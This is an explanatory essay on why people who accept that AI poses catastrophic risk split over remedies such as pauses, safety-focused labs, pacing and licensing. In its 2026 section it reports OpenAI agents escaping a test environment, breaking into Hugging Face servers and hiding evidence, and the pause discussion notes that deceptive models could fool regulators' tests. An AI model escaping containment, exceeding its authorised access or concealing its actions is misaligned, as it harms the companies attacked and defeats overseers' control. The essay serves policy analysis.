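# Why people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about what to do, and whether that blocks action

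## What agreement on AI risk covers and what it leaves open

Many researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), several heads of their companies and a growing number of legislators accept that the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They back very different ways of preventing it. Some want to pause development, and some want governments to license developers or control the supply of chips. Others build the most advanced systems themselves, arguing that careful people should be among the leaders. This disagreement may explain why governments have done so little, but that explanation rests on several assumptions, each of which could be false.

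The *hazard* in this debate is the catastrophe that advanced AI could cause. A *remedy* is any policy or action meant to reduce the danger, such as a statute, a treaty or a company's decision to slow down. People share *hazard agreement* if they accept that the danger is real, whatever they think anyone should do about it. They have a *remedy disagreement* if they share hazard agreement but disagree about remedies. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them.

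Most remedies for the risks of frontier AI need *collective action*, meaning action that works only if many people or organisations take part or consent. A bill needs a majority, and a company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. When collective action fails, the *status quo* continues, which here means that companies keep training more capable models.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

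The clearest record of agreement that AI is dangerous is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It states that the world should treat reducing the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. *Dan Hendrycks*, Time's profile of the Center's director, puts the number of signatories at more than 500. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

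The signatories deliberately kept the statement to twenty-two words because, the Columbia Journalism Review reported a week later, they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks had told the New York Times that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. In game theory, a belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who had kept quiet about extinction could now point to a list of names. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, likewise expresses hope for open discussion and public attention, and proposes no policy.

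The sentence therefore states a priority without proposing a remedy, unlike the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training or the 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. People with opposed plans could sign it. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had also signed the pause letter, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei went on building frontier models. The signatures on the sentence are good evidence that these people agree AI is dangerous, but no evidence of which law any of them would accept.

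Disagreement with the statement is just as hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) reports a survey of Americans on whether they agreed with the statement and why. In the organisation's earlier survey, 59% had agreed and 26% had disagreed. In the new sample 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers grouped their written reasons by theme. The most common reason, in 36% of the disagreeing responses, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Another 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet, and 8.8% said that people would keep it under control. Only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, or about 7% of the whole sample.

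So the statement combines two claims, that the hazard exists and that it ranks with nuclear war, and many respondents objected to the ranking. Rethink Priorities suggested that some of them might support action on AI anyway. It is also hard to tell what the 59% who agreed had accepted, because the researchers did not code their comments, many of which simply repeated that AI was risky. People can also worry about extinction and still be optimistic about AI. In another survey by the same organisation, 48% leaned towards expecting more good than harm from AI, while 31% expected more harm.

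### What raised concern in 2026

For three years, most politicians knew of the hazard only as something experts predicted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long sequences of actions on their own) had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. About 700 agents took part, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026), and they tried to hide or erase the evidence. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been working their way through other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and that nobody had realised what they were doing. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective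 acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI's announcement and a similar one by Anthropic about its own models came about a week apart.

On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

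Neither event settles how large the danger is. The break-in was a real loss of control over AI agents, but it caused a familiar kind of damage, an intrusion into computers. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Coxon gave up his equity when he left, so he fits poorly with sceptics' long-held suspicion that AI companies advertise the danger to make their products look powerful. His resignation is testimony about what insiders believe, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong.

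The exchange that followed shows how people can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about what to do. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on *alignment* (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but said the company was trying its best, and he was still working there. Coxon, who had left, suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

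### What people accept when they accept the risk

Coxon and Hubinger had roughly the same event in mind, but other people who call AI dangerous may not. Some fear *misuse*, in which criminals or states use AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. Others fear *loss of control*, in which AI systems pursue ends nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Still others worry most about *concentration of power*, in which a government or company uses AI to dominate everyone else. One respondent to Rethink Priorities called the extinction risk overblown and saw much more danger in governments turning the technology on their own people. That person rejected the statement but could still support some remedies, though probably not one that gives a government sole control of the most powerful systems.

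People who agree that AI is dangerous also have harms of different sizes in mind. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe by most standards, but far short of extinction. A senator who speaks of "catastrophic risks" may mean damage on that scale or extinction.

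The 2023 statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, recalled Elon Musk telling him 10–20%. These are personal estimates, and nobody has a tested method for producing them.

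The gap matters a great deal when a remedy has drawbacks. Suppose a remedy would halve the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 1% would expect the remedy to remove half a percentage point of risk, while someone who puts it at 50% would expect it to remove 25 points, fifty times as much. If the remedy would also delay new medicines by years, the first person may refuse it and the second insist on it, even though they agree on how well it works and how much harm the delay would do.

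What people want to do about AI risk also depends on when they expect the danger. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Someone who expects the same danger in forty years can fully accept that it is real and still prefer to wait until researchers know more. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents reasoned that because AI cannot cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. Some may have assumed, without saying so, that there would be time to respond later.

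People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore agree on less than a list of signatures suggests, and some of their apparent disagreements about remedies are really about how dangerous AI is. When one person demands a ban and another a reporting rule, they may have different theories of politics, or they may have different estimates of the risk.

### The claim and its three premises

The claim that disagreement over remedies blocks action on AI has three parts:

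1. Enough decision-makers accept the danger to act on it, if they could settle on a remedy.
2. Those decision-makers split over remedies.
3. The split, rather than something else, prevents or delays action.

Action here means a remedy that takes effect and changes how developers build or release frontier AI, so speeches and hearings do not count.

How many decision-makers are "enough" depends on who can block a change. A US federal law needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature, so a few people who can withhold consent may matter more than a hundred who cannot. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of the 535 voting members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action after Coxon's posts. Solender also found little sign of urgency among congressional leaders, and one senior Democrat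 on a committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. But John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and had said that it would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. If the people who can block a change reject the danger, or accept only a mild and distant version of it, the claim fails at the start, because unity among those who are alarmed would not have given them the votes.

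A long list of proposals is weak evidence of a split, because Congress could pass several of them together. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Lieu pressed his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for prudence and said that AI must flourish, but he had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu. Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat like Lieu, wanted mandatory reporting of incidents, co-sponsored one AI bill and asked to co-sponsor Lieu's.

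A split over remedies matters if supporters of one remedy would rather keep the status quo than accept another. There are signs of this outside Congress. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, supported Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to slow down but opposed regulation that would require it. It would count against a serious split if the same sponsors backed different remedies, or if most people worried about AI would accept their second choice rather than get nothing. So would a finding that people who agree on how likely the danger is and when it would arrive also agree on what to do, because the disagreement would then have been about the danger itself.

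The claim that disagreement over remedies causes inaction is the hardest to test, because other causes were present at the same time. AI companies have largely lobbied against regulation, as The Indian Express notes. When Solender wrote, the House had four working days left before the November election. Some members disliked a proposed select committee on AI because it might take work from existing committees, an objection about jurisdiction rather than about which remedy is best. Many politicians also fear losing a race with China. Any of these could have stopped a bill that every worried legislator supported. Opponents of all regulation can also use the disagreement among experts as a reason to wait.

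Testing whether disagreement over remedies blocks action means asking what would have happened if the same people, under the same pressures, had backed a single remedy. It would count against the claim if a proposal failed even though people worried about AI united behind it, or if a law passed while they still disagreed. If leaders never brought a bill to a vote because they wanted no bill at all, that would suggest a different cause. The claim would be supported by a vote or negotiation in which supporters of one remedy helped defeat another, leaving in place a status quo that both groups thought worse.

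## Pausing development or building it at safety-focused companies

A *pause* is a halt to training or deploying more capable models, for a fixed time or until a stated condition holds. A *safety-focused frontier lab* is a company that builds frontier AI on the argument that careful developers should be among the leaders. Prominent supporters of each approach signed the 2023 extinction statement. The two approaches conflict when a pause forbids the training runs that such a company needs to stay among the leaders, but a careful company could accept some kinds of pause.

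### The six-month letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to a copy of the text, *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, the signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *FAQs about FLI’s open letter calling for a pause* adds that the request applied only to the few organisations that could train models of that size, and did not cover other AI research or products already on the market.

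The Guardian (2023) reported that by September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures but had not led to a pause. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, said he had not expected it to stop the companies. He thought executives had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom". If he is right, competition kept the companies from pausing, and disagreement over remedies had little to do with it.

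Still, the people who were worried about AI had not really agreed on six months either. Later in 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing among forecasters, activists and others who thought AI might destroy the world. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the letter's six-month pause. He said people had signed the letter to support one or another of the positions it compromised between. Most participants also expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the pause would have changed nothing.

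### Four kinds of pause

The letter called for a pause of fixed length, which would end on schedule regardless of what had happened in the meantime, so it would work only if people used the time well.

A conditional pause, which Alexander calls "surgical", begins just before dangerous AI arrives and lasts about as long as the pausing side's lead. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so a month of study is more useful late than early. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can wait almost two years and still be first. Nobody knows how close the danger is or how long the lead is, so supporters suggest being very cautious about both. The attraction is that a single company far enough ahead could pause alone, without a treaty or an agreement among rivals. OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised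 something similar.

A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency that can tell safe models from dangerous ones. David Manheim, one of the debaters, proposed a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. The agency would let small models through and test the largest, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander pointed out that such regulators tend to err by blocking good products along with bad ones. Someone who fears extinction may accept that, even though it is a depressing prospect for someone who mainly fears spam. The agency would then depend on its tests, but a model that had learned to deceive its examiners would pass them, and a sufficiently powerful one might do harm from inside the test environment. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, though they were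 far less powerful than this scenario assumes.

People who expect the tests to fail tend to want an indefinite stop, which Rob Bensinger defended in the debate. Such a stop would become harder to enforce over time. Governments can watch large data centres and refuse to export advanced chips, but training methods become more efficient every year and ordinary computers become faster. At some point anyone could train a dangerous model on a laptop. Most participants therefore thought any pause would be temporary. Alexander tested this with an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI for 2040. When he severely restricted everyone's computing power in the tool, the latest date he could get was 2070.

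### Why a pause might backfire

Hardware would keep improving during a pause in training large models, so companies could use several years of improvement at once when the pause ended. Critics call this a *compute overhang* ("compute" means computing power). Gradual progress lets researchers find faults in fairly simple systems, but a sudden jump might produce a model far more capable than any they have studied.

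A longer pause leads to a bigger jump. If the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months and 32-fold in ten years. So the objection is weak against the 2023 letter but strong against a long pause that ends suddenly. Governments could shrink the jump by lifting a long pause in stages, but Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against any pause, doubted they would manage it. She expected pressure to lift everything at once as countries outside the agreement caught up.

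A pause could also let others take the lead. If the United States stops and China does not, China catches up and the danger is no smaller. Among companies, a badly enforced pause would mainly slow the careful developers, because they are the most likely to obey it.

Whether this happens depends on what each side wants. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and FLI that models a race between two players. The inputs are the gap between them, the advantage that the winner gains, the cost of losing control of the technology, and how uncertain they are that the prize exists. Depending on those numbers, there are four outcomes:

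- Both players pause.
- Both players race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each is afraid that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake.

The objection about losing the lead fits the last case best. In the third case, good verification might be enough, because neither player wants to race if the other has really stopped. The larger each side believes the winner's advantage to be, the fewer the circumstances in which any agreement makes sense. FLI campaigns for restrictions on AI, so it has a stake, but this last result is unhelpful to its cause as long as leaders on both sides describe AI as a winner-take-all contest.

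Belrose listed ten bad effects of a pause. For example, reckless researchers would move to countries that had not joined, and illegal labs would rent computers there. Legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety research would need government approval. Five of the ten effects require a country that stays outside the agreement, so they are objections to a partial pause. The other five, such as the loopholes and a bitter political fight over when to lift the pause, could arise even if every country joined.

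The debaters disagreed about whether history shows that countries can restrain a powerful technology. Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that they do not give one up. Manheim replied that arms treaties had limited the spread, and that countries had successfully banned ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary pause could become permanent, as some moratoria have. Alexander thought a permanent pause would itself be a disaster. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI, humanity had at least a 50% chance of being dead or in serious decline within a century. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

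### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried again on 22 October 2025, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, given in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

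The proposed ban on superintelligence is an indefinite pause on one kind of AI. It would limit a system's ability rather than its size, so companies could keep training larger models that fell short of superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that no reasonable version of the ban would substantially affect AI development in the next few years. If he is right, people who fear future systems could support it alongside people who want the products available now. But someone would have to decide which training runs come too close to superintelligence. That becomes harder as AI systems do more to build their successors, because a company may not know in advance how capable the resulting system will be.

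Critics objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and that a ban might drive the work into secret programmes. Tegmark answered that legislators could settle the wording once there was enough political will for a ban. Laws often develop in that order. Deferring the wording also means that signing this statement, like signing the 2023 sentence, leaves much of the remedy undecided.

### The argument for a safety-focused lab

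Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. He set out the reasoning behind the company in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. With a point from his earlier essay about authoritarian states, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could bring great benefits and great harm.
2. The size of the danger is not fixed. It depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models.
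3. Many organisations can build powerful AI. If a careful company refuses to take part, others go ahead anyway, perhaps under authoritarian governments.
4. A careful company can invent safety methods, publish them, and show that caution is compatible with commercial success.
5. Rivals copy its practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers.
6. The overall risk is therefore lower than if the company did not exist.

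Amodei calls the fifth step a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The argument fails if any of several premises is wrong. If Anthropic's presence makes the whole field move faster, the third step understates the harm of taking part. If rivals copy only the practices that require little of them, the fifth step achieves little. The second step may be the most important, since it assumes that careful work is enough to make AI safe. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If aligning a superintelligence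 needs a discovery that nobody has made, a careful company could follow every procedure and still build something it cannot control. This is a real concern because Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

### Promises to stop

A safety-focused lab can make an *if-then commitment*, a promise to adopt a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has blocked such requests. Anthropic's version is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the policy requires further safeguards as models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk.

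Commitments like this could appeal to people who wanted a conditional pause, because they set a trigger that outsiders could look up. They could also appeal to the companies, which had to give up little until a dangerous capability appeared.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

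The reasoning resembles that of a surgical pause, whose length depends on the leader's head start. A company two years ahead can pause for nearly two years without falling behind, but a company with no lead can't pause at all. If two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, even if both believe their models are unsafe, and each can truthfully point to the other as the reason. The old promise would have stopped at least one of them. Under the new rule, a pause in a close race, when it may matter most, would depend on governments or an agreement between the companies.

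Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise is weaker than a commitment to stop at a test threshold, because outsiders can check a test result more easily than a chief executive's beliefs. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice in time that he was wrong, or why he would then stop.

### Do these labs speed up the race?

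Amodei accepts part of the critics' case. He writes that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing that Anthropic's progress pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could have much of the good influence without leading.

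David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This challenges the argument for founding it, which was that others would build frontier AI anyway, because a company at the front helps decide how fast the others go. A commenter on the forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* goes further and calls Amodei one of the people most responsible for the race that Anthropic uses to justify itself. The accusation comes from a heated thread, and the commenter does little to separate Anthropic's influence from OpenAI's or Google's.

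Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Labs can also argue that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Belrose made a similar point in the 2023 debate, saying that theorising before interesting AI systems existed had led researchers to dead ends.

Some evidence suggests that rivals copy safety practices. When Anthropic offered outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, OpenAI promised the same within a day. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of training. The case for safety-focused labs is much stronger if rivals also copy larger sacrifices, and the February revision suggests that Anthropic was not counting on that. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic, so both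 sides are guessing about the overall effect.

### Two camps or two plans

Around the time of the 2025 statement, Tegmark divided people who work on AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, because its members think someone will build it regardless and their own company or country had better be first. Camp B does not want anyone to race, because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable or to put humanity out of power. Both camps had signed the 2023 sentence. Tegmark invited the heads of all the US frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement and reported that none did.

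He did not claim that a person's employer settles the matter. AI researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, and an employee of one leading company told Tegmark that only fear for their career had stopped them from signing. A chief executive might refuse to sign because they want to race or because they find the wording too vague to support. There is little doubt about Amodei's view, because he has since called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

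*Plan 1 and Plan 2* is a reply to Tegmark by someone who is pessimistic about alignment but dislikes the talk of sides. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, when people know how to do it safely. Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. Someone can think Plan 1 would be safer but work on Plan 2 because Plan 1 looks hopeless, or campaign for Plan 1 and be glad that others are preparing for its failure. The author believes that Plan 2 receives far more money, so even people who put more hope in Plan 2 might do more good by contributing to Plan 1.

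Some researchers hold this mixed view. They want ambitious global coordination, along with safety work in case that fails, but they do not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone, so they fit neither of Tegmark's camps. His division better describes company heads, who have to decide whether to start the next training run. A commenter under the reply noticed the same thing, that someone who is not trying to stop the race and thinks their own side is the safest has a reason to go faster.

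### Where the remedies collide

A safety-focused lab could continue much of its work during a pause, including studying existing models, testing safeguards, publishing findings and protecting its models from theft. It would also have more time for this work. If every competitor stopped at once, the companies' ranking would stay roughly the same, so a careful lab would lose little of its influence over the others. A temporary pause that covers everyone is therefore compatible with the reasoning behind such labs, even if their leaders do not want one.

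The two remedies conflict over whether to train the next frontier model. A pause would forbid every company from training it, but a lab that wants to stay among the leaders has to train it. A pause that bound only some companies would make the conflict worse, because a careful lab that obeyed would fall behind rivals that did not. Supporters of such labs can accept every warning about the danger and still oppose such a pause.

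The labs can also obstruct a pause. If they speed up the field, diplomats and legislators have less time to arrange one. When the head of a company known for taking AI risk seriously calls a pause infeasible, he makes it easier for politicians to dismiss the idea. Amodei also wants to keep the US lead with controls on chip exports, but a worldwide pause needs China's consent, which may be harder to get if its government sees the pause as a way to keep China behind.

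Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, a question he credits to Alexander. If Amodei answered yes, he would disagree with pause supporters mainly about feasibility, and a treaty that both sides could check might change his mind. Mowshowitz presumes the answer is no. In that case, even a perfect treaty would not satisfy Amodei, because he thinks companies can build AI safely and that the benefits are too great to give up.

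### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a middle course between the two remedies. He called for *pacing*, or slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer by helping to build the next generation of AI (*recursive self-improvement*). His other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

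Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He wrote that trying to solve their alignment problems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, the models had become a "gold mine" of insight, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is very close to the argument for a surgical pause, which also saves the delay until there are models worth studying, though Amodei would slow down at that point instead of stopping.

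His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess alignment during and after training. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

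In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid such an agreement, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

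Anthropic committed only to the first step. As Infobae points out, it promised to let others watch it but did not promise to slow down. Any slowdown depends on rivals, the US government and eventually China. That is consistent with Amodei's view that stopping alone gives the advantage to whoever continues, but it means he could publish the essay and keep training at full speed.

Each step also has practical weaknesses. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. By December, Mowshowitz judged that the companies were letting evaluators in but giving them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

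The speed limit is even harder to check. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The governments whose help Amodei needs were also unwilling. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

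Several rivals praised the essay within days but endorsed different things. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The Indian Express reported that he welcomed federal rules but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. His own proposal was for a standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would test frontier models.

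Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added, according to Outlook India, that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but it would not slow capability gains inside the companies, which is what pacing means. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, backed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) notes that he did not want a handful of companies in charge. He also wanted academics and other countries to have a say. Of the three steps, the evaluators had the clearest support, and nobody had agreed to a specific rate of progress.

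David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, thought this fell far short. He told The Indian Express that AI companies were doing something that "could kill us all", and that regulation was not enough. He called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier development. If the next models may be uncontrollable, somebody will still end up building them under slower progress. Krueger did not say he would block pacing if a moratorium proved impossible, so his criticism does not show that he prefers the status quo to Amodei's plan.

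Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown for the opposite reason, arguing that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. He said users will not want agents that disobey them, and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that his main example was Meta's Muse model, which the company had delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. He also said that labs should put most of their computing power into products for people rather than recursive self-improvement.

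These incentives are real, but they are weakest for the largest disasters. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after an extinction no one would be left to hold it liable. It is also unclear whether Zuckerberg fears a catastrophe at all. If he does not, he and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is as much as about what to do.

Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators, so Meta could accept a version of the first step, but he refuses the second. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down while Meta carried on at its own pace, Meta would gain on them, and each of them would have a reason to leave the agreement.

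## Licensing, compute controls and open weights

Meta could spoil a voluntary slowdown by refusing to join, but a law on who may train or release powerful models would apply to it regardless. *Licensing* requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. *Compute controls* limit or monitor the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Governments also have to decide what to do about *open weights*, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about all three, partly because one of these policies can defeat another.

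### How a licence would work

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him as saying the agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could "take that license away". His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was more tentative. It asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for both developing and releasing such models, with internal and external testing before release.

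A full licensing system has five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A planned model passes a threshold, such as an amount of computation or a dangerous ability.
2. **Application.** The developer tells an agency what it wants to train or release and how it will control the risks.
3. **Tests.** The agency, or someone it trusts, examines the model and its safeguards.
4. **Permission.** The agency says yes, says no or attaches conditions.
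5. **Withdrawal.** The agency takes the licence back if the developer breaks the conditions or a new danger appears.

A licensing law could require a developer to get permission to train a model or only to release it. An agency that licenses only releases can block a model that would help customers build weapons, but it can't stop a model from escaping from a test inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. People who mainly fear loss of control therefore have a reason to want permission required before training. But at that point there is no model to test, so the agency would have to judge the developer's plans, its record and the size of the training run.

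### From licences to tests

Altman did not press the idea for long. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he said the country should keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that was stricter than this but weaker than a licence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines it clause by clause. Under the blueprint, developers would have to submit frontier models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests them. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the results. The rule would therefore restrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff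 to test their models on time.

Eight days later Anthropic asked for more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed rules for frontier models like those the Federal Aviation Administration applies to aeroplanes. An independent body would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei had previously asked only for transparency, because he thought nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew enough to write good safety rules. He said the evidence had since become undeniable, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

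The company's detailed framework, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, is more cautious than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

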